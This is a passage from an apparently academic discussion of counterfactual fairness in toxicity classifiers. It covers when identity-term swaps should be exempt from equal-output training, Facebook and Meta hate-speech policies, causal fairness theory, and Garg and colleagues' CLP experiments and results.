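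One safeguard is to require developers to justify each exemption by identifying something in one version that is missing from the other and that matters under the rules, such as an insult, an accusation or a false presupposition. "Some people are gay" contains none of these, so it would not qualify. A developer could still invent a reason, but others would have a specific claim to dispute.

Exempting a pair removes only the pressure towards equal scores, and the ordinary classification loss still penalises wrong scores. Wrongly exempting a symmetric pair may therefore cause an error, but enforcing equality on an asymmetric pair guarantees one.

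Symmetric pairs may be far more numerous, though, so the balance depends on the numbers. Consider a type of pair of which a share π is asymmetric. At best, enforcing equality causes no errors on the symmetric pairs and one on each asymmetric pair, for an average of π. Suppose that without the constraint the classifier averages 0.1 errors per symmetric pair and 0.3 per asymmetric pair. Exempting the whole type is then better if

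$$0.1(1-\pi) + 0.3\pi < \pi$$

which is true when π is greater than 1/8. If the classifier is more biased and averages 0.5 errors per symmetric pair, π must be above about 0.42. These rates are invented, but they show what is right about the objection: the more biased a classifier is, the more selective its exemptions need to be.

### Different meaning or greater harm

Two sentences in a pair may get different labels because the swap changes the meaning or because it changes the harm, and the second reason exempts far more pairs from equal outputs. Changes in meaning exempt only particular sentences, and someone has to read each sentence to find them. If differences in harm also count, almost every hostile sentence is exempt when the swap replaces a vulnerable group with a less vulnerable one, and a list of vulnerable groups would be nearly enough to identify these pairs.

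| Swapped pair | Different meaning? | Unequal harm from the same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" / "Some people are straight" | No | No, as neither does harm |
| "That's so gay" / "That's so straight" | Yes | Does not apply |
| "I despise gay people" / "I despise straight people" | No | Yes, if gay people are more vulnerable |

Harmless sentences like the pair in the top row stay symmetric whether the argument rests on meaning or on harm, so accepting the argument from harm would not justify the false alarms that first prompted this research. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues appealed only to meaning, while Garg and colleagues mentioned both stereotypes and attacks on vulnerable groups without separating them.

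### The case for protecting vulnerable groups more

In 1989, the legal scholar Mari Matsuda made an influential case for considering harm, proposing that American law punish racist speech only if it meets three conditions. Its message must be of racial inferiority, it must target a historically oppressed group, and it must be persecutory, hateful and degrading. Because all three conditions must hold, she expected the rule to restrict less speech than broader alternatives would.

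The condition about oppressed groups follows from Matsuda's view of racism as a structure that keeps some groups below others. Racist speech helps maintain that structure, but hateful speech against a dominant group does not. Her example of the latter was Malcolm X's description of white people as devils, which he later retracted. She accepted that such statements hurt, but thought the harm was of a different degree, partly because members of a dominant group can more easily retreat to places where they feel secure.

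Critics asked how a court would know which groups are oppressed. She answered that wealth, health, social mobility and survival rates provide evidence, and that a group that achieved equality would lose its special protection. She found it harder to deal with cases where members of one oppressed group attack another, and did not think their own oppression should always excuse them. Such cases are even harder for a toxicity classifier, because it usually has no information about the speaker.

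In 2022, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre took a middle position on hateful speech by members of oppressed groups, such as the sermons in which Nation of Islam leader Louis Farrakhan called white people devils and snakes. Some theorists think such speech does little harm because the speakers lack authority. Lepoutre replied that an ordinary white passenger who shouts racist abuse at an Arab woman on the subway may also have little authority, yet these theorists generally agree that he can seriously harm her.

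Philosophers explain the passenger's power in several ways. He may have high standing in a small circle even if most people despise him, or the other passengers may lend him authority by staying silent. Lepoutre pointed out that both explanations also fit speakers from oppressed groups. Farrakhan, for example, led an organisation of about 50,000 members.

History and frequency do separate the cases. A long history of discrimination gives the passenger's words force, and the woman has probably heard similar abuse many times. In a society that white people dominate, insults against them have no comparable history, and they hear such insults less often.

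This difference matters more for some harms than for others. History and repetition make an insult more wounding, but a violent assault is serious whatever the history, and hateful speech against either group can incite one. Lepoutre concluded that general hate speech laws should protect every group because they cover many harms. A law against one specific harm, such as serious psychological injury, might reasonably protect only vulnerable groups.

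If he is right, whether a pair is asymmetric depends on which harm the classifier's labels record. "Black people are snakes" and "White people are snakes" would be symmetric for a classifier that detects incitement to violence, but could be asymmetric for one that estimates psychological injury. Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a comment would drive readers away, which is closer to psychological injury. Most hate speech policies cover several harms, which is a reason to treat such pairs alike.

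### The case for group-neutral rules

The argument from harm relies on harms that are hard to measure. In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Bennett (2016) complained that advocates of regulation often assume harms that earlier scholars had only proposed. Doubts about the size of these harms do not affect the case for allowing different outputs on pairs that differ in meaning, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

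Vulnerability also varies from place to place. Christians are a dominant group in the United States but a small and sometimes persecuted minority elsewhere, so a global platform could not use one list of vulnerable groups. Separate national lists would be awkward because people in different countries read the same posts. Any list would leave out some groups that could reasonably claim a place on it, and whoever controls the list could use it to reduce a group's protection.

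Group-neutral rules avoid these choices but can still disadvantage a vulnerable group. If people attack Black users more often or more viciously than white users, moderators who treat each post equally and miss the same share of attacks on both groups still leave Black users with more or worse abuse. Facebook has tried both approaches.

### Facebook's rules from 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Angwin and Grassegger reported on internal documents that Facebook used to train its moderators. According to one slide, the hate speech rules protected white men but not female drivers or black children. Facebook protected groups defined by one or two characteristics such as race, sex and religion. It gave much less protection to a "subset" defined partly by something else, such as driving. Black children were a subset because age was not a protected characteristic, as ProPublica later explained.

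An attack on "white people" and the same attack on "black people" were therefore symmetric under these rules. The subset rule made other pairs asymmetric for reasons unrelated to stereotypes or vulnerability. Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because he had named only a subset. It removed a post in which the poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, and disabled her account for seven days.

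Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the rules as a way to serve a worldwide community that disagrees about what people should be free to share. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it".

Facebook's own research later supported part of her criticism. According to documents that The Washington Post described in November 2021, the company asked more than 10,000 users in 2019 to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten they rated worst, five were about Black people and two about LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. Yet according to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of removable hate speech expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust towards white people and men.

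These ratings do not show how much the choice of group mattered, because the posts also differed in wording, and a violent comment about white people was among the worst ten. To isolate the effect of the group, Facebook would have needed ratings of the same sentence with different identity terms. Some benchmarks now use this comparison to test language models.

The researchers proposed that Facebook automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted one of five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Facebook would still have deleted direct threats against any group, and users could have reported other posts. Executives rejected the plan in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups, since it would have ended automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans. A document prepared for them also warned of resistance from "conservative partners".

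Facebook did approve a narrower change, which stopped the automatic deletion of contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported that this meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. It also scored types of attack by expected harm, and gave "Gay people are disgusting" a higher priority for removal than "Men are pigs".

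All these comments still counted as hate speech under the written rules, and users could report them. The same pair could therefore be symmetric for a classifier that predicted whether a comment broke the rules and asymmetric for one that predicted how urgently Facebook should remove it. Developers need to know which of these their classifier predicts before deciding whether to enforce equal outputs.

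### Meta's policy since January 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025. The Independent reported that the new version no longer banned comparisons of protected groups to filth or faeces, and that it narrowed the ban on calling them criminals to cover only violent or serious criminals. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy still defines its protected characteristics without favouring particular groups, and it now counts age when a post mentions it together with another protected characteristic. An attack on black children could therefore break the rules today. But several provisions make the right label depend on the group named:

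| Swapped pair | Treatment under the policy's wording | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| "No Muslims allowed!" / "No Christians allowed!" | Prohibits both | symmetric |
| "No Muslims allowed!" / "No immigrants allowed!" | Prohibits only the version about Muslims, because immigrants have protection only from the most severe attacks | asymmetric |
| "Jews control the media" / "Methodists control the media" | Names the claim about Jews as a harmful stereotype and lists no similar claim about Methodists | probably asymmetric |
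| "Muslims are mentally ill" / "Gay people are mentally ill" | Prohibits only the version about Muslims | asymmetric |

The rule about Jews and the media resembles Matsuda's approach because the policy defines harmful stereotypes partly by their historical use against specific groups. The policy's list also includes comparisons of Black people to farm equipment. The previous version banned that comparison too, along with descriptions of women as household objects and of transgender people as "it", but the new version mentions neither of those descriptions.

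The rule about mental illness works in the opposite direction. The policy generally prohibits calling a protected group mentally ill, but makes an exception for claims based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. As written, the exception covers straight people as well as gay people, so swapping those two terms is symmetric, but the exception probably exposes gay and transgender people to many more such claims.

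Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that presenting the new rules as more neutral than the old ones was "a farce and a lie". In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, objected to the word "transgenderism" in the policy and wrote that Meta's rules must be neutrally framed to be legitimate. Meta did not commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. In March 2026 the company was still "assessing feasibility" of new wording, as the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD noted, and the word remains in the published policy.

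### Who decides which pairs are exempt

The exception for mental illness shows why people may distrust exemptions, which let whoever writes the rules give some groups less protection. But enforcing equal outputs everywhere also involves a decision, because the developer who lists the identity terms treats them as interchangeable in every sentence, usually without reading the sentences.

Equal-output training is also a poor way to correct an unfair policy. Suppose a developer thinks Meta should protect gay people from claims of mental illness, and trains a classifier to give such a claim the same score whether it is about Muslims or gay people. Any two equal scores satisfy the penalty, so the classifier might flag both claims or neither. To get the intended result, the developer would have to change the policy and relabel the examples.

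Making the exemptions public helps. Facebook kept its rules secret in 2017, so outsiders learned how it treated subsets only from leaked documents. Meta now publishes its policy with a log of changes, so critics can object to a specific provision, even if the company does not act on their objections.

Written rules do not settle every case, however, and people and systems decide the rest. Meta has relied more on user reports since January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, so enforcement depends partly on which posts people choose to report. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, a response to the Oversight Board, says the company uses classifiers alongside more advanced AI and human reviewers. It also says the classifiers' training data will include posts on which the advanced AI has acted. If that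 AI treats a symmetric pair as asymmetric, the classifiers may learn the same mistake.

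## Which influences of an identity term on the output are legitimate

Exempting a pair from equal outputs allows its identity term to change the score, but the change can have both legitimate and illegitimate causes. A classifier may give "That's so gay" a high score partly because the sentence is an insult and partly because "gay" appeared mostly in abusive text in the training data. Research on causality offers ways to separate these influences, although that research began with decisions about people.

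### Changing a person and changing a word

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They made this precise with a causal model, which consists of background factors *U*, observed variables, and equations that determine each observed variable from its causes. Let *A* be a protected attribute such as race, *X* the person's other features and *Ŷ* the prediction. Write *Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> for the prediction that results when the model sets *A* to *a*, regardless of its usual causes. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features *x* who actually belongs to group *a*, each possible prediction *y* is as likely under any other value *a′* as under *a*:

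$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps: infer the background factors from the person's actual features, change the attribute, and recompute everything that depends on it.

*Counterfactual Fairness* gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and crash more often. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and *U* is aggressiveness. A member with *X* = 3 has *U* = 2. Had she not belonged to the group, *U* would still be 2 but *X* would fall to 2, so a premium based on *X* alone charges her for her race. Basing the premium on *X* − *A* avoids this because *X* − *A* equals *U*. The insurer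 therefore needs to know her race to remove its influence. Blindness, which hides the identity term from the classifier, has the same weakness as a premium based on *X* alone because it leaves in other words that depend on the identity term.

Counterfactual token fairness differs from Kusner and colleagues' definition in two ways. First, the attribute belongs to the group that a comment mentions, which may have no connection to the comment's author. Second, a swap holds every other word fixed, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the attribute does not cause. If the people in "Christians go to church" had been Jews, the writer would presumably have mentioned a synagogue, but a word swap produces "Jews go to church". Garg and colleagues noted that their version implies a simple causal model of how people produce text. In effect, that model assumes that the choice of identity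 term does not influence the other words.

### Whether a social category can change on its own

Some critics entirely reject the idea of changing a person's race or sex in a model. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argued that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. On her view, measuring a causal effect alone cannot show that an action was discriminatory, because showing this also requires an account of what a category such as race means in a society and a moral theory of fair treatment.

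Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, directed the objection at modularity, the assumption that each causal link in a model can change without disturbing the others. Suppose a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. If the links are modular, every Catholic could switch from Mass to a Saturday service at a temple and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this because they think such practices are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen is part of what water is, and they make the same argument about sex and race.

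They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes is irrational, but it isn't discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If teachers had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be far more serious. A model that leaves out a category's social meaning therefore leaves out what makes the discrimination wrong.

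Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists regard race as a product of history and power, so nobody can change one person's race while leaving that history alone. The remaining view, that race is a biological trait, is scientifically outdated. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, which is not quite accurate because the definition lets the attribute's effects change too. But the definition does require a model that separates the attribute from its effects, a separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

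### Whether editing only the text avoids the problem

Garg and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that they change words in a text, not anybody's identity. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends the same approach on philosophical grounds. Its main example is a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically black or white names and counted the callbacks. They changed a signal of race without changing race itself. Similarly, a dealer could list an original painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer, though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. This would show how authenticity affects price, even though the value of authenticity is a matter of social convention.

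Weinberger's defence holds only if the signal reliably tracks the category. Bertrand and Mullainathan first surveyed people about the names, and dropped "Maurice" and "Jerome" because respondents did not perceive them as black names. The identity term clearly refers to a group in "Some people are gay", but in "That's so gay" it may not refer to gay people at all, so swapping it is a poor test of how a classifier treats comments about them.

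Even when the term does name a group, the group's social meaning can still affect how readers interpret the text. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make this point about experiments that change only how people perceive someone's race. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where observers watch a woman move her lips and wave a small stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, the observers see a witch casting a spell, but otherwise they see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. Changing only the hat and warts changes how they describe the whole scene.

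In the joke about a Muslim boarding a flight, replacing the word "Muslim" changes how readers understand "say your prayers". Editing text avoids the question of what it would mean for a person to change race, but it guarantees only that the spelling of the other words stays the same.

But a change in how readers understand a sentence does not always justify a change of label. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite a 1996 review by Kunda and Thagard, according to which people are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black than if he is white. Two invented sentences illustrate the problem: "A black man pushed past me on the stairs" and "A white man pushed past me on the stairs". Readers may picture the first as more violent, but the writer reports the same act in both, so a classifier that detects descriptions of violence should score them alike. Readers may be adding a stereotype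 that the writer never used, whereas the writer of the joke about the flight relies on one to make a point. Telling these cases apart takes both knowledge of the society and a view of what is fair, as the critics say.

### The closest possible world

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to restrict swaps with an idea from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On the philosophers' account, "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is true if the window stays whole in the possible worlds most like ours in which she does not throw it. Worlds in which somebody else throws a rock at that moment are less like ours, so they do not count.

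The account depends on how one ranks possible worlds by similarity to ours. Lewis's rules were, in order of importance, to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, to match particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, to avoid small violations, and to keep the remaining facts roughly similar. Some cases are still hard to rank. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, yet a world where the button fails might seem closer to ours than a world after a holocaust. Kasirzadeh and Smart concluded that similarity is vague even for ordinary events and doubted that anyone knows how to apply Lewis's rules to social categories.

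Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treated a version of the hateful post about Mexicans that names Hispanics instead as a close counterpart, and one that names women as a distant counterpart. They required equal outputs only for close counterparts, and measured closeness by the likelihood a language model assigns to each version.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use closeness to decide which suppositions to consider, whereas Stalnaker and Lewis start from a supposition, such as "if the post had been about women", and use closeness to find the worlds in which to evaluate it. That supposition has its own closest worlds, and "then it would not have been hate speech" may well be true in them. The original theory doesn't imply that a classifier may treat groups differently when a supposition is remote. One could define closeness so that only features relevant to the label count, but measuring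 it would then require knowing whether the swap changes those features, which is the original question.

### Two routes from the term to the score

A causal diagram states the question more directly. In its simplest form it has two routes from the identity term to the classifier's output:

- identity term → what the sentence conveys → score
- identity term → weight that the classifier learned from the term's frequency in toxic comments → score

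The frequencies don't depend on any single sentence, but they determine how much the word raises the score of any sentence that contains it. A swap changes both routes at once, so the CTF gap measures their combined effect.

A well-known dispute about university admissions has the same structure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount that in the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it disappeared within departments. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) regarded the influence of sex through choice of department as fair and any direct influence as unfair. They therefore called a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair paths.

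Counterfactual fairness is the strictest version of this standard. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that it is equivalent to the general standard when every path from the attribute to the decision is forbidden. *SPARC* (2024) calls the strict version too restrictive where an attribute legitimately affects the true outcome, as sex does for diseases that occur mainly in one sex. CTF is the strict version for text, since it forbids both routes.

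A small invented classifier shows the consequences. Let *h* be 1 if a sentence conveys contempt and 0 if not, and let *t* be 1 if its identity term is "gay" and 0 if it is "straight". The logit is

$$g = -3 + 5h + 2t$$

The 5 belongs to the first route and the 2 to the second. Blocking only the second route means replacing the 2 with 0.

| Sentence | *h* | *t* | Score | Score with the second route blocked |
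|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Some people are straight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| That's so gay | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| That's so straight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The symmetric pair now has equal scores, and the asymmetric pair keeps most of its difference. Enforcing equality on both pairs would instead require the weight on *t* to be 0 for the first pair and the two weights to add up to 0 for the second, so the weight on *h* would also have to be 0. The classifier could then no longer detect contempt for anyone. A real network has many more features and would lose less of this ability, but enforcing equality on both pairs would still tend to weaken it.

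*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines two terms that help specify which influences to allow. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, such as an applicant's choice of department. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If a developer treats what the sentence conveys as a resolving variable, the identity term may affect the output only by changing what the sentence conveys.

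Kilbertus and colleagues also distinguish two default attitudes. A sceptic forbids every path unless a resolving variable justifies it. Someone with the "benevolent" view allows every path unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy for the group, such as a person's name. The two agree about the diagram above if the developer treats the learned weight as a proxy, but they can disagree when a third path is added. Suppose a classifier raises the score of any comment about transgender issues because discussions of them often turn abusive. A sceptic would block this influence, while someone with the benevolent view would allow it until somebody marked the subject as a proxy. The sceptical default suits moderation better, because developers are trying to stop classifiers from penalising harmless mentions of a subject.

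No amount of data on outcomes can replace this choice. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no criterion based only on the observed attributes, features, labels and predictions can determine whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, because different causal diagrams can produce the same data. Equalized odds is such a criterion, so meeting it does not show which causal path produced a score. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which restates their framework, describes marking variables as requiring "deliberate judgment calls".

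### Whether the two routes are really separate

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the usual analysis of the Berkeley case, because the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man. A parallel objection applies to separating the influence of a word's meaning from the influence of its frequency in toxic training data. People have long used "gay" as an insult, which is why "That's so gay" conveys contempt and also why so many toxic training comments contain the word.

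An identity term's effect on a sentence's meaning and the association a classifier has learned for that term can still change separately. Dixon and colleagues weakened the association by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, which did not alter what any sentence means. The effect on meaning also varies between sentences, while the association may stay the same. For example, "My brother is gay" contains the same word as "That's so gay" but does not express contempt.

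Slurs are a harder case. Nearly every use of a slur conveys contempt, so its frequency in toxic comments is good evidence of what it conveys in a new comment. Preventing the classifier from using that frequency would lose this evidence, but allowing it penalises people who have reclaimed the word.

### When invariance costs accuracy

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what a classifier gives up when an identity term, or anything else, must not affect its output. Let *Z* be the thing that should not matter and *X*(*z*) the text that would have existed had *Z* been *z*, with all else fixed. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, with probability 1,

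$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

If *Z* is the identity term and swaps produce the alternative texts, this is CTF with no tolerance.

Veitch and colleagues divide the information in a text into three parts. *Z* does not affect the first part, written *X*<sub>Z</sub><sup>⊥</sup>. It affects the second, which has no influence on the label *Y*. The third part is information that *Z* affects and that does influence the label. An invariant predictor can use only the first part. They call the association between *Y* and *Z* purely spurious if

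$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

which means that anyone who knows *Z* and the unaffected part would learn nothing more about the label from the rest of the text.

This condition applies to a whole population of texts. One hypothetical population consists of equal numbers of comments that begin with a sentence like "Some people are gay" or "Some people are straight" and continue with other remarks that determine the label. In the training data, 60% of the comments about gay people and 10% of those about straight people are toxic, only because of where the developers collected them. If a classifier cannot interpret the other remarks, it does best on this data by flagging every comment about gay people and passing the rest, which is right 75% of the time. An invariant classifier would pass everything and be right 65% of the time. On a forum where the two percentages are reversed, the first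 classifier's accuracy falls to 25%, while the invariant one's stays at 65%.

Veitch and colleagues found the same pattern in Amazon reviews. They trained a language model to predict whether readers found a review helpful, on data in which 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. When they changed the shares to 80% and 20%, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models they had penalised for letting predictions depend on sentiment did better, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. They also proved that if the association is purely spurious, the best invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case loss across all settings with the same causal structure. The proof requires some further conditions, including that every value of *Z* occurs with more than one label.

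The condition fails for comments like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Changing the term adds or removes contempt, which influences the label and so belongs to the third part of the text. An invariant classifier cannot use this contempt, even if it helps predict the label in every setting. The classifier therefore loses accuracy on other forums too, unless readers there no longer take the phrase as an insult.

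Whether an invariant predictor satisfies equality of odds depends on how the labels arose. It does if the text follows from the label, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes to explain it. Toxicity labels usually follow from the text, because raters read a comment and then judge it. In that case, if a hidden common cause explains the association between term and label, an invariant predictor gives every group the same distribution of scores, which can conflict with equality of odds.

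These results assume that the unaffected part of a text is statistically independent of *Z*, an assumption Veitch and colleagues call their main limitation. Hateful comments about different groups tend to concern different subjects, so the assumption probably fails for hate speech. Training methods that equalise the distribution of scores between groups would then discard more information than necessary. CLP avoids this problem because it compares each text with an edited copy.

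CLP can also block the second route without blocking the first. Garg and colleagues noted that a developer can leave asymmetric counterfactuals out of Φ(*x*), the set of swapped versions on which training enforces equality. In the invented classifier above, enforcing equality only on "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" sets the weight on *t* to 0, because nothing else distinguishes the two sentences. That also lowers the score for "That's so gay" from 0.98 to 0.88, even though the penalty excluded that sentence and its counterfactual. In a real network, the correction may carry over less completely because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

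## Applying the constraint only to non-toxic text

Developers need a way to recognise asymmetric counterfactuals before they can leave them out of Φ(*x*). The first proposal, from Garg and colleagues, uses the labels already in the training set. Their filtered version of CLP applies the penalty only to comments that raters marked as non-toxic. Training still compares "Some people are gay" with its swapped versions, but if raters marked "That's so gay" as toxic, that comment contributes only to the ordinary classification loss.

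### The case for exempting toxic comments

Garg and colleagues reasoned that asymmetric pairs arise when a comment is toxic only because it attacks one vulnerable group. Suppose the joke about a Muslim boarding a flight is toxic with "Muslim" and harmless with each of 34 other identity terms. If the training set contains the version about Muslims, all 34 swaps change the right label. If it contains the version about Methodists, only the swap to "Muslim" does, so a penalty that draws one of the 34 swaps at random makes a wrong comparison about 3% of the time. Garg and colleagues also expected the toxic version to be more common, because people who repeat a stereotype usually direct it at the group it concerns.

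They conceded that the filter misses some asymmetric pairs, such as those involving "black power". Comments containing the phrase are often harmless, so the filter keeps them, and the penalty can then pull their scores towards those of the same comments with "white power". Most other swaps, such as "Asian power", are also harmless, which fits the argument about numbers. But the harmless version is common here, whereas Garg and colleagues expected it to be uncommon in asymmetric pairs generally. The friendly question to "you boys" about fishing is a worse case, since many of its swaps could sound mocking.

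The filter also exempts pairs that should stay under the constraint. "All Muslims are terrorists" and "All Jews are terrorists" are both toxic, so a classifier should flag both, but the penalty no longer applies when it flags only one. Unlike ordinary CLP, the filtered version cannot use unlabelled text, because the filter needs labels.

### The experiment

Garg and colleagues tested the filter alongside blindness, augmentation and ordinary CLP. They trained convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short runs of words, on 160,000 public comments from Wikipedia. They used 35 of Dixon and colleagues' 50 identity terms in training and held back the other 15, including three two-word phrases, to see whether any improvement would extend to new terms. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on a private collection of comments from another forum,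 where identity terms were more frequent.

The table gives the CTF gaps on those forum comments:

| Method | Non-toxic, training terms | Toxic, training terms | Non-toxic, held-out terms | Toxic, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.062 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
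| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

For the training terms, blindness removes the gap by design, and CLP nearly removes it once λ reaches 1. Little of this carried over to the held-out terms, where the best model reduced the gap on non-toxic comments only from 0.091 to 0.076 and the filtered model did slightly worse than the baseline.

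Garg and colleagues also tested their models on template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues, in which every pair is symmetric. On these, the filtered and unfiltered models at λ = 1 had identical gaps, 0.015 on non-toxic sentences and 0.007 on toxic ones. Augmentation raised the gap on non-toxic sentences from 0.180 to 0.226.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed attacks

None of the methods seemed to reduce accuracy on the main test set. AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model. But that test set came from Wikipedia, where relatively few comments contain an identity term, so a change that affects only those comments could easily leave the AUC almost the same.

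On forum comments that contain one of the training terms, models with smaller CTF gaps passed more of the harmless comments but caught fewer of the toxic ones at a threshold of 0.5. With a light penalty (λ = 0.05), the average difference between groups narrowed from 0.084 to 0.058 in true negative rate and from 0.082 to 0.078 in true positive rate. With a heavy penalty (λ = 5), the difference in true negative rate narrowed further, to 0.041, but the difference in true positive rate widened to 0.112, meaning that the detection of toxic comments became less even across groups.

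Some of the missed attacks may reflect lower scores overall, which a site could offset by lowering its threshold. To look for other causes, Garg and colleagues compared the baseline's mistakes with those of unfiltered CLP at λ = 5 on toxic comments that contain identity terms. One author judged that 27 of the 83 comments caught only by the baseline had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 caught only by CLP.

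If the 27 comments had been distributed at random among all 103, the chance of none falling in the smaller group would be about one in a thousand. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, although it depends on the judgement of one author, who knew the hypothesis. Asymmetric counterfactuals also account for only a third of the comments CLP missed. That author found none for the other 56, so CLP must have missed those for some other reason.

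In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College trained on the same kind of Wikipedia data but measured fairness on Civil Comments, because the original forum data are private. CLP again reduced the gap and raised the true negative rate, but the true positive rate fell much more sharply than in the original study as λ increased. Their model with a high λ had a gap near zero mainly because it labelled most comments non-toxic, including toxic ones. They suspected that the mismatch between the training and test comments made the loss of true positives worse. The filter made little difference in their experiment. At λ = 1, the gap on non-toxic comments was 0.030 with the filter and 0.038 without it, compared with 0.064 for the baseline.

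### Why the exemption did not protect toxic comments

Although the penalty never applied to toxic comments, the gap on them fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as low as the unfiltered model's 0.010. It would have stayed well above zero if the filter had worked as intended. Garg and colleagues concluded that the filtered model was giving equal scores to asymmetric pairs. They saw no advantage over ordinary CLP and left the filtered model out of their later comparisons, so they did not report how many toxic comments it missed.

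An average gap of 0.029 does not quite prove their conclusion. Toxic comments also have symmetric counterfactuals, for which a small gap is desirable, and these could hide larger gaps on the asymmetric ones. The average gap on asymmetric pairs could be at most 0.087 if they made up a third of all pairs, but as high as 0.29 if they made up only a tenth.

The stronger evidence comes from inside the network. It stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same list wherever the word appears. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. Garg and colleagues averaged it over pairs of identity terms:

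| Model | Average similarity between identity terms |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.87 |
| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 5 | 0.81 |

Training with unfiltered CLP made the classifier treat "gay", "straight" and "Muslim" almost identically, much as blindness does. The main difference was that an identity term on its own received an average toxicity score of 0.12 under unfiltered CLP, while the blindness placeholder scored 0.54.

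Once two embeddings are close, swapping the words cannot change the output much in any sentence. Write *e*<sub>a</sub> and *e*<sub>a′</sub> for the embeddings of two identity terms, and suppose the logit changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance that a word's embedding moves. Then for any text *x* that contains the term once,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le K \, \lVert e_a - e_{a'} \rVert$$

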